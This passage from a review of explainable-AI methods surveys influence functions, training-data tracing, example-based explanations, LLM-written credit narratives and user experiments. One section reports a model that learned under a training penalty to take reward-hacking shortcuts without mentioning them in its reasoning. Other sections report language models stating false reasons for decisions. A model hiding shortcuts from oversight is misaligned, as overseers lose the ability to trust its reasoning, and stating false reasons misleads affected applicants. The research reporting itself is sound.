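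TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, needs no Hessian. Many models learn by adjusting their parameters slightly after seeing a few training cases, and each adjustment also changes the loss on the case to explain. TracIn credits those changes to the training cases that caused them. Replaying every adjustment would be impractical, so the usual version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model that engineers save during training:

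TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and η is the size of the adjustments at each one. The score is positive when learning from z tends to reduce the loss on z′. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by deliberately mislabelling 10% of a set of 50,000 training images. They ranked the images by how strongly each one influenced the model's loss on that same image, because mislabelled images tend to have a strong influence on their own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is good evidence that TracIn finds mislabelled data, but it doesn't show that the examples it picks out would help anyone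 understand a prediction.

TracIn can also be fast enough to explain a decision while the customer waits. A company can compute and store the gradients for its training cases in advance, then find the ones closest to the new customer's. This turns the influence calculation into a nearest-neighbour search that compares gradients instead of incomes and debts. Neither formula applies directly to tree models, which don't learn by making small adjustments to smooth parameters.

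### The insurer whose examples were outliers

The insurer that Bhatt and colleagues call Organisation F deployed influence functions to look for drivers similar to each customer, so that it could show the customer how it had priced those drivers. Calculating the Hessian made this too slow.

When the insurer let the calculation finish, the results were still not useful, because many of the most influential drivers were outliers who were important to the predictions for all drivers and resembled none of them. Outliers rank highly under Koh and Liang's formula because a case that the model fits badly has a large gradient, which gives it a large influence on many predictions. Garima and colleagues had the same problem with TracIn and removed misclassified training examples from their lists to get a clearer pattern. A faster method could therefore have removed Organisation F's delay and still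 returned the outliers.

The outliers may really have affected every premium, in which case the explanation was faithful. But the insurer wanted similar drivers and chose a method that finds influential ones. A nearest-neighbour search would have found similar drivers quickly, though it wouldn't have shown what the model had learned from them. These difficulties make it unsurprising that data attribution came last in the 2026 survey.

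### Tracing a language model's text

Developers' most visible efforts to trace outputs to training data now focus on language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The tool highlights passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. For one of Ai2's models, it searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds.

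The software is fast because the text is sorted in advance, like words in a dictionary, so it can find any passage without reading everything. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks those documents by how many relevant words they share with the conversation. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and a user could open a matching web page to check the claim.

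This kind of matching finds training text that resembles the model's answer. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't read the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Ai2's 2025 announcement of a later family of models, *Olmo 3*, nevertheless promises "full traceability back to training data". The search also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code and found that renaming variables broke up the matches, so for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

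Influence methods could in principle find the causes, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models on a full collection of text and again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained on the full text had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether the influence methods identified the removed sentences.

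At most 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the relevant pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", compared with 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. When a model had learned from Wikipedia that Paris is the capital of France, the influential sentences were more likely to mention only one of the two places than both, though many were still loosely relevant. The method that saved computation by leaving out the Hessian altogether was consistently the least accurate.

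Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled every gradient to the same length to stop outliers from dominating. As a side effect, very short texts gained weight, and 22% of the top examples for facts were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Their models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones could behave differently, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) found the scores for single documents too noisy to show which parts of the training data supported which skills, so he aggregated them over 576 combinations of topic and format. Aggregate scores can help a developer choose training data, but they can't show a user which single document was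 behind an answer.

Users may not notice the difference between a training example that resembles a model's output and one that influenced it. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows people who generate music with AI which songs in the training data are most similar to their output. The 26 people who tried it were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers describe these songs as influences, but a similar song may have had little effect on the output.

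### When the example is somebody's record

A lender that shows the applicant Ana's record reveals her income, debts, missed payment and default. Leaving out her name may not protect her privacy, because a colleague or former partner could recognise her from the other details, and a real application contains many more. Someone could also collect records by submitting invented applications and noting the nearest neighbour returned each time.

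Outliers add to the problem because unusual people are the easiest to recognise, and Organisation F's method would have shown the same unusual drivers to many customers.

The lender could blur its records into ranges, but with incomes grouped from 30 to 40 and debt ratios from 40 to 50, Ana and Ben would look identical, although she defaulted and he repaid. Bhatt and colleagues mention another remedy, a differentially private model, whose training limits how much any one person's record can affect the results. This protects the people in the data by shrinking the same effects that influence functions measure. Showing a customer the original records would still be unsafe.

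Examples are easier to use when the reader is already allowed to see the cases. A loan officer can look at past customers' files, and a radiologist can compare a patient's scan with similar ones from the same hospital. A streaming service that recommends a film "because you watched" another takes its example from the viewer's own history. House sale prices are public in many places.

### Comparable house sales

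Property valuers estimate what a house is worth from recent sales of similar houses, known as comparables. Garima and colleagues used TracIn to look for comparables in a model's training data for houses in Palo Alto, an expensive Californian city. The training examples that most supported the model's predictions came from elsewhere in the Bay Area and from Sacramento, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and one was on the island of Santa Catalina. A valuer would be unlikely to use a house on an island hundreds of miles away as a comparable, even if it had affected the model.

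Valuers also adjust the price of each comparable for its differences from the house they are valuing. Zhang and colleagues built this step into explanations of AI predictions. One of their displays includes a comparable that sold for $600,000. Adjusting its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, adjusting for better condition adds $2,800, and adjusting its distance from the city centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $570,700. Similar adjustments lower the price of a second comparable from $710,000 to $662,300. The weighted average of the two adjusted prices is $620,200, compared with about $659,000 without the adjustments.

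A reader can question each step. For example, an extra $44,800 for being a twentieth of a mile closer looks more like a quirk of the model than a fact about house prices. The model predicted only $504,600 for this house. The $620,200 figure is higher partly because it starts from real sale prices, and the model had underestimated both comparables. The figure therefore estimates the house's value rather than explaining the model's output.

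Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in an experiment with 330 people recruited online:

- comparables alone
- comparables with a linear formula fitted to them
- comparables with straight-line adjustments, which they calculated with LIME
- comparables with "trace" adjustments, which follow the model's output through a series of small changes

Each participant saw one kind and estimated either house prices or salaries, giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. They saw one to four comparables at a time.

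People with trace adjustments made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Two comparables led to better estimates than one, but errors rose again between three and four. Participants rated all the explanations as similarly helpful, so asking customers which one they like wouldn't have identified the most effective one.

The experiment measured how well people estimated a value, which is different from understanding why a model refused a loan. The researchers also supplied the comparables, and good ones are hard to find. In separate interviews, some of the five property professionals said they struggled to find enough similar sales. They liked the small steps, but one objected that the imaginary houses in between had no real market price. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend the method to ordinary people for everyday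 tasks.

In an earlier study with 25 students, Zhang and colleagues observed how people use unadjusted examples. Some students relied on the closest one or two and ignored the rest. Others noticed that the model had underestimated all the comparables, so they raised their own estimates. Examples reveal this kind of error well because they show predictions next to real outcomes, but the reader still has to work out how much each difference between an example and the case at hand matters.

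The adjustments supply that missing information. They are feature attributions that use a real case as the baseline. For the toy applicant, the lender could start from Ben's score of 37.5, then subtract 1 point for her lower income and half a point for her higher debt ratio to reach her score of 36. The most successful example-based explanation in the experiment therefore included feature scores. The straight-line adjustments were also feature scores, but they didn't improve people's estimates, probably because they followed the model less closely.

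## How explanations are put into words

The toy lender could send the applicant a written explanation instead of scores, targets or other people's records. A template could turn the largest feature scores into stock phrases, or a language model could rewrite the scores as a narrative. If a language model had made the decision, the lender could prompt it for an explanation. The applicant might not be able to tell which method the lender had used, but the methods differ greatly in how accurately their explanations reflect the way the decision was made.

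### Templates

To build a template, someone writes a phrase for each feature. For each refusal, the software finds the features that cost the applicant the most points and prints their phrases in order. The toy applicant lost 12 points for her debt ratio, 10 for the missed payment and 2 for her income. A template that gives two reasons would write:

> We refused your application because your debt payments are high for your income and you have missed a payment.

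The same scores always produce the same letter. With three phrases and two reasons per letter, only six different letters are possible, so the lender's lawyers could read all of them in advance. This is useful in countries such as the US, where the law requires lenders to state their main reasons.

The letter still has the same weaknesses as the scores. If the baseline debt ratio were 42 instead of 30, for example, the same template would mention her missed payment and her income but not her debts. The first letter also gives two reasons without stating that removing either one would have got her the loan.

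A stock phrase can also be false for some recipients. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that assigns higher risk to customers with either very few or very many accounts. The phrase "you hold many accounts" would be false for a suspicious customer who had just opened a first account. Whoever writes the template has to notice this and write separate phrases for low and high values.

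Language models write more varied text than templates, but a good template may do almost as well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, using reports on worn cutting tools in computer-controlled milling machines. The language model received the predicted state of the tool, the confidence of the prediction, a code for the recommended action, and scores and trends for the five most influential features. Experienced engineers, who didn't know where each report came from, rated the language model's reports above those from a basic template and an enhanced one, but the enhanced template achieved most of the improvement over the basic one. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the value comes from organising the evidence, which doesn't require a language model.

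### Narratives written from scores

Developers who want a narrative usually give the language model more than a list of scores. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, use a prompt that describes the data, explains what SHAP values mean, and gives the applicant's full profile next to the averages for accepted applicants. It also includes the predicted risk, the cut-off and the three features with the largest scores. For the toy applicant, a language model might write:

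> We couldn't approve your loan, mainly because your debt payments take up 44% of your income, well above our reference figure of 30%. You have also missed a payment. Your income of 36 thousand is a little below our reference figure of 40 thousand, which had a small effect.

Everything in this letter matches the scores and the application. But the language model could just as easily have written, "Your missed payment suggests that you are struggling to keep up with your debts." The lender's formula doesn't use the reason for a missed payment, and the applicant may have missed hers simply because she changed banks. The sentence would still sound reasonable and make the letter flow better.

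A letter could also misstate the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose another applicant has the same debt ratio and missed payment but an income of 42 thousand. Her income adds 1 point to her score, but the lender still refuses her. A letter saying that her "modest income" counted against her would be false, though she would have no reason to doubt it.

Text built from a template contains either mistake only if someone wrote it into one of the template's phrases. In a narrative, only the prompt keeps the wording consistent with the scores, and the language model may not follow it.

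Other systems differ in what they give the language model. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) presents a Python package that adds text from OpenAI's GPT to SHAP's output, using feature names and descriptions that the developer provides. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline for energy systems that also passes on scores for how faithful and stable the explanation is, which the language model can use as a basis for expressing doubt.

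*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) chooses between SHAP, LIME and a third method for each case and writes separate versions of the explanation for engineers, experts in the field and non-technical readers. SHAP and LIME often disagree, so two patients' explanations could differ because of the method rather than their health. A language model simulated the readers who gave the average satisfaction scores of 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, so the scores are weak evidence that real people like the explanations.

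### The credit-risk audit

Pratama and Tseng added written explanations to the credit model whose SHAP ranking had hidden the role of past defaults. They generated the text with Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt contained the predicted risk, the borrower's full profile and the four features with the highest combined SHAP and LIME scores for that borrower. Each of the four had a sign showing whether it raised or lowered the risk. The prompt also listed the features that mattered most to the credit model overall and those to which the model's output was most sensitive. The researchers set Phi-2 to choose the most likely next word, so the same prompt always produced the same text.

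They then compared one narrative with the scores, using three checks:

- **Membership:** every feature in the text is one of the four in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the text is right about whether each feature raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the feature with the largest score.

The narrative failed all three. The borrower was a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the model put the risk of default at 94%. Phi-2 attributed the high risk to the borrower's age, income, home ownership status and plans for a venture. Of these four factors, only renting had raised the risk according to the scores, and the other three had lowered it. The size of the loan had the largest score, about three times the next one, but Phi-2 didn't mention it.

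Pratama and Tseng count three reversed directions, but at most two of them contradicted a score that Phi-2 had received. One of the three was for age, which was not among the four features in the prompt, so Phi-2 had no score for it.

Giving the language model only four features also discards information. On average, the top four carried 72.3% of the total size of a borrower's scores, and reaching 80% typically took six. Pratama and Tseng didn't test a longer list, so the audit doesn't show whether one would have prevented any errors. The short list doesn't explain why Phi-2 left out the loan size, which was the first feature listed. It may have contributed to the claim about age, because the prompt included the borrower's age without a score. A developer could avoid such gaps by including in the profile only features whose scores are in the prompt.

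### How often narratives are wrong

Pratama and Tseng present their audit as a single documented failure and don't estimate how often such failures happen. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on 400 unfavourable predictions, 100 each from datasets on German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and American law students. Another language model, without access to the correct answers, extracted each feature's value, direction and rank from the narratives. The researchers then compared these with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand, and 94 were entirely correct.

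| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct | Directions correct for German loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

The percentages are averages over narratives that each covered about three features. For the German loans, they imply that at most 6 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100 narratives got a direction wrong, compared with at least 40 of GPT-4o mini's. A bank that uses a small model to save money therefore takes on a much higher risk of such errors.

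In 86% of the errors of direction, the language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Many of these errors match common assumptions. In the German data, having no checking account and having a "critical" credit history both counted in the applicant's favour, which few people would guess, and GPT-4o mini never described these features correctly. Having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour every time, but the model's explanations presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, in line with the common assumption that employers value long experience.

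The language models also produced false reasons when the top features did not explain the result. For a third of the school pupils, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the pupil still fell short of a strict cut-off. In some of these cases, two of the models produced text stating that pupils who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

This tendency fits Phi-2's mistakes better than one explanation Pratama and Tseng give, that what the language model had learned about credit overrode the scores. Phi-2 presented an income of $92,000 as a risk, but most people would expect a high income to help. It seems more likely that Phi-2 started from the high predicted risk and presented whatever was in the profile as a reason for it.

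Errors of this kind can affect some groups more than others. More women than men in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini therefore gave the right direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding people's sex from the language model wouldn't fix this, because the error depends on experience.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show these disparities but showed a different one. When the prompt included race, it told 38% of non-white law applicants, compared with 12% of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but it took up part of a 250-word limit, and narratives that included it covered fewer of the applicant's other features.

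### Checking the text afterwards

Pratama and Tseng recommend running their three checks on every narrative and sending a template instead if any check fails. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes how to repair the narrative. One AI agent extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text and compares them with the SHAP table. A second agent looks up the correct entries and sends instructions for a revision.

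Either approach would catch the false claim about the "modest income" but miss the claim that the toy applicant was struggling with her debts, because that sentence contains no wrong value, direction or rank. A lender could forbid causal claims in the prompt, but the narrative would then read much more like a template.

### A narrative system in use at a bank

OCBC uses narratives to help its staff find money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model built from decision trees scores customers on 280 features, and Tree SHAP calculates each feature's contribution. The ten features with the largest contributions go to a language model on the bank's own hardware, so customer data never leaves the bank. The prompt contains each feature's name, value, SHAP score and direction, along with instructions to cite only these features, avoid speculation and list the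 features behind every warning sign.

The bank OCBC first gave its analysts SHAP charts, but the analysts found them slow to interpret and had to know how each feature was defined. Written narratives replace a feature name such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" with "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". Analysts said the narratives helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible, although Zhang and colleagues do not report how much time this saved.

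To choose a language model, evaluators scored three candidates' texts for 20 alerts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which. The winner, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 4.20 for factual accuracy and 2.90 for completeness. The others scored 3.65 and 2.55 for accuracy. Common errors included exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes tenfold, and misinterpreting the ratio of money coming in to money going out.

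All 20 alerts in the evaluation concerned confirmed money mules, so even a poorly supported story would lead the analyst to the right conclusion. The greater danger is a convincing story about an innocent customer, which the evaluation couldn't test, even though about one in nine of the new system's alerts were false.

The share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% under the bank's old rules to 89%, in a deployment that had run for one month with three analysts. Most of this improvement probably came from the new fraud model. The bank introduced the narratives at the same time and didn't measure their effect separately. OCBC is still a clear example of a firm putting SHAP scores into words for live decisions. The readers are trained staff who can investigate further and who make the final decision.

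### When a language model explains itself

A language model given a case, such as a loan application, can make a decision and state reasons for it. No separate method calculates what affected the decision.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Written reasoning or an explanation can therefore influence the model's decision only if it comes before the decision. Even then, other computation inside the model may also influence the decision.

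A language model can also generate reasons for another model's output. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) studies predictions about which products shoppers will buy again. In the study, a language model picks the relevant features from a summary of the shopper's behaviour, without access to the predicting model or its attribution scores. The researchers don't present these choices as an explanation of any particular model, and they use Tree SHAP and integrated gradients for comparison. If a company sent such text to customers as the reason for a decision, the stated reason would be a well-informed guess.

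Researchers can't look up the correct reasons for a language model's decision, so they test what follows from the reasons it states. *ReSS* (2026), which covers predictions from tables of data, replaces every feature the reasoning didn't mention with "unknown" and runs the model again. If the predictions are still accurate, the stated features were sufficient. A model could pass this test by mentioning every feature, because nothing would be replaced. *ReSS* also counts cases where the reasoning refers to nonexistent features, misstates values or compares them incorrectly. These counts reveal false statements about the data, but reasoning that describes the data accurately can still have little to do with the decision.

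Another test is whether the stated reasons help people predict what the model will do. Suppose a language model had learned to copy the toy lender's decisions, and its explanation for refusing the applicant was that her debt ratio was above 40. Anyone who believed this would expect approval at a ratio of 39. But the lender's formula gives her 48.5 points at that ratio, so a faithful copy would still refuse her, and the prediction would be wrong.

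*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this test with other language models making the predictions, and finds that explanations help on the whole. An explanation counts as highly misleading if it leads every predicting model to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the most advanced models and about 15% for two small ones. A minority of these failures occurred because the model gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which no explanation could have predicted.

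These rates can't be compared directly with the error rates for narratives. A narrative counts as correct if it matches the SHAP scores, even if the scores misrepresent the model. The prediction test sets a harder standard because it compares an explanation with the model's behaviour. It's also closer to what the toy applicant needs, since she wants to know what the lender would do if her debts were lower.

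### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

A model's stated reasons can become less faithful when developers train the model on them. Developers reward a model for output that passes some test, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that pass the test without doing the task properly. Developers can often spot a shortcut by reading the model's written reasoning, where the model may describe it openly.

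Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures. During the training run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

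If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, including 11 silent ones, there were 126 at the end, including 46 silent ones. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number fall from 89 to 80 and thought the problem was going away.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report about a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so these aren't figures for Gemini 4 Argon itself. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore a likely cause of the decline in the first run, though two runs are not many. At the end of the first run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful to read.

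A lender could easily create the same problem on purpose by penalising a language model for citing applicants' ages. The model might stop mentioning age but continue to use it. The lender could check by changing the age on an application, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes.

### Whether words compete with scores

In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 respondents reported difficulty explaining results to end users, making it one of the two most common problems. Templates and narratives address this problem without replacing feature attribution. OCBC calculates SHAP values for every alert that it explains in words, so it could truthfully select both "feature attribution" and "natural language" in a survey. Some of the eight survey respondents who used explanations based on a language model may also have used feature attribution. The use of narratives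 could therefore grow without reducing the use of feature scores.

Published systems that use a language model to put explanations into words mostly start from SHAP or LIME scores, probably because developers already have them. A language model could describe counterfactuals or similar borrowers just as easily.

The reasons a language model gives for its own output are the only real rival to feature attribution. They don't require scores, so they also suit tasks without obvious features, such as answering a customer's email. A credit model built from decision trees can't give such reasons because it doesn't produce text, so any written explanation of its decisions has to come from another source.

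## How people perform with each type in experiments

Feature attribution might dominate simply because it serves people better than the alternatives. Researchers have tested this by giving people different explanations of the same predictions, but they have measured different things. For the toy lender, an experiment could test:

- which explanation the applicant would rather receive (preference)
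- whether she feels that she understands the decision (felt understanding)
- whether she can say what the lender would do if her debt ratio were 39 instead of 44 (prediction of the model's behaviour)
- whether she would notice that the missed payment was a mistake in her file (detection of errors)
- whether a loan officer who sees the explanation makes better lending decisions (decision quality)

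An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. A loan applicant may find "missed payment −10" clear and still wrongly conclude that correcting her file wouldn't get her the loan.

### The FCA's experiment with 8,860 people

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether explanations help people spot bad credit decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 8,860 UK adults. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five invented cases and chose whether to accept or challenge the lender's decision. They knew the lender used an algorithm that could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers.

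The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- A data-centric explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the averages for past applicants.
- A features-based explanation listed only the features the algorithm considered, how important each one was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
- A combined explanation added the sources and averages to the features-based list.
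- A combined explanation with a rule also stated the exact condition for approval.

The table shows the share of correct judgements in the data-centric group and, for each other group, the difference from that share in percentage points. All differences of 2 points or more are statistically significant.

| Lender's decision | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
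| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal due to wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal due to overreliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

In the wrong-data case, the explanation mentioned a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile, so participants could find the error by comparing the two. The other two errors were in the algorithm's reasoning. One applicant earned £180,000 and used only 11% of the available credit, but the algorithm based its decision only on a debt collection account. Another earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored this income. Information about features helped people slightly with the wrong data but made them considerably worse at challenging the faulty reasoning.

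Belton and colleagues suggest that wrong data was easier to spot in a shorter list, and that people who know an algorithm's logic may check whether the algorithm followed it but forget to ask whether it is sensible. The results for the two combined explanations, which differed only in whether they included the rule, support the second idea. People who saw the rule were 12 points less likely to challenge the overreliance on one feature and 5 points less likely to challenge the ignored features. However, the experiment wasn't designed to establish the cause.

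The data-centric group accepted correct decisions about as often as everyone else, so its members weren't simply more suspicious. But the overall ranking depends on the mix of cases. The features-based explanation gained 2 points on wrong data and lost an average of 8.5 on faulty reasoning. If a lender's errors were otherwise like these, wrong data would have to be more than four times as common as faulty reasoning for the features-based explanation to perform better overall.

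The label "faulty reasoning" depends on predictions made for the study, because the applicants were invented. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if they had predicted that the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant who thought a debt collection account was reason enough to refuse such an applicant was marked wrong, although a real lender might have agreed.

People who performed worse often felt better informed. In the data-centric group, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision and 62% thought they had enough information. With the features-based explanation, these figures rose to 78% and 74%. The share who could identify the most important feature also rose, from 67% to about 85%, but this knowledge didn't make participants better at judging the algorithm's decisions.

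The experiment compared information about features with a plain list of data, but it had no group for the main alternatives, counterfactual and example-based explanations. Participants also saw everything in tables, and people might respond differently to a SHAP chart.

### A direct comparison on loan applications

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared feature importance with three other types of explanation. After eight practice cases, 288 people, most with little experience of lending, accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group worked without AI, and another saw an AI model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: feature importance as SHAP scores in a bar chart, an if-then rule, three similar past applications,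 or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

Cau and Spano expected the feature scores to lead to the most accurate decisions, but the results didn't support this. The estimated benefit was slightly larger for counterfactuals than for feature scores, and neither benefit met the study's strict threshold for significance. Participants rated the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than the feature scores.

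An additional analysis separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Cau and Spano report that when predictions were correct, counterfactuals made people rely on them more but tended to reduce accuracy. These findings can't both be literally true, since anyone who agrees with a correct prediction makes a correct decision. The figures make more sense as differences between the two kinds of case. On that reading, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right.

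That effect would be valuable, but the evidence for it is weak because each group had only about 48 people, and each person saw only three wrong predictions in the main session. The AI's stated confidence influenced people much more clearly than any explanation did. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would follow a prediction.

The task may also have put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because participants played the lender. Neither Cau and Spano nor Belton and colleagues asked participants to work out how a refused applicant could get approved, which is the task counterfactuals are best suited to.

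### Estimating house prices

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared feature scores with two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one value for each changed feature, such as a debt ratio of 36. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as any debt ratio from 30 to 36. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI model's help, and each saw feature scores, one kind of counterfactual or no explanation.

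When participants could see the AI's prediction, those with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those without an explanation. Feature scores and point counterfactuals brought no significant improvement, though point counterfactuals only narrowly missed the threshold. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior, but the differences between the three explanations weren't statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that intervals are better than points.

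In the next part of the experiment, participants saw new houses without the AI's help and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either estimate. This is evidence against the common hope that people who see enough explanations will learn how the model behaves. The intervals seem to have helped people use the predictions they were shown, but not anticipate new ones.

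Finally, participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. The interval group chose the AI's more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all ten features of the house. With three features hidden, all the groups relied on the AI at similar rates. Röber and colleagues treat reliance as a sign of trust. Relying on the AI was generally sensible because people made larger errors on their own, but relying as readily on a worse model would be harmful.

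### Reading too much into an explanation

A person can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for both with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation of a medical prediction, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

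When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 68% of participants answered correctly with a feature-importance chart, 53% with a counterfactual, and 85% with a map of how the prediction changed with two features. Participants also found the feature-importance chart easier to understand than the counterfactual.

The order reversed for statements that couldn't be judged from the explanations. With counterfactuals, 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", and significantly fewer did so with feature importance. For example, some people concluded from a ranking of features that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, although the ranking didn't show whether each feature raised or lowered the risk. People who made this kind of mistake with feature importance were more confident than those who avoided it.

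Even the 39% is close to the one-third expected from random guessing. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. People seem to expect an explanation to answer whatever question they have, and counterfactuals only partly prevented this expectation.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to feature attribution, because the chart showed global importance while the counterfactual concerned one person. SHAP scores for a single prediction show whether each feature raised or lowered it, which would prevent some of these mistakes. Readers can still make others, such as the applicant's wrong conclusion about her missed payment.

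### What people prefer and find fair

How fair an explanation seems depends on whether people can compare it with others. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote four kinds of explanation for invented decisions, such as those about loans and car insurance. One listed the influence of each input. Another, similar to a counterfactual, stated how much each input would have to differ to change the outcome. A third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation.

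In one experiment, 325 people saw either one kind of explanation throughout or none. The kind they saw made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same applicant, as if four lenders had each refused her. They rated the process as less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer, especially compared with a counterfactual explanation.

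Interviews with 19 other people suggest some reasons. One interviewee thought it was unfair to assume that an employee would perform badly because a similar colleague had. The same person approved of telling a rejected loan applicant that £2,000 more income would have been enough, because it gave him an alternative.

A refused applicant usually gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with, so the experiment with 325 people is closer to her situation. A lender that chose its format by showing customers several side by side could easily overestimate how much the format matters to them.

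The situation also affects which type of explanation people want. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations of smart-home devices that follow fixed rules. People favoured a simple statement of the cause when they were short of time, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. The sample is very small and the devices didn't use machine learning, but the distinction fits lending well, where an analyst with a hundred alerts to review wants to know the cause and an applicant wants to know what to do about the decision.

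People's preference for an explanation can't be used to measure how well they perform with it. In the comparables experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the most effective explanation got about the same ratings as the others.

### How well specialists use feature scores

Engineers see local explanations most often, so how specialists perform with them matters more in explaining why feature scores dominate than how the public performs. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP, and six used charts from a generalised additive model (GAM), which is readable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

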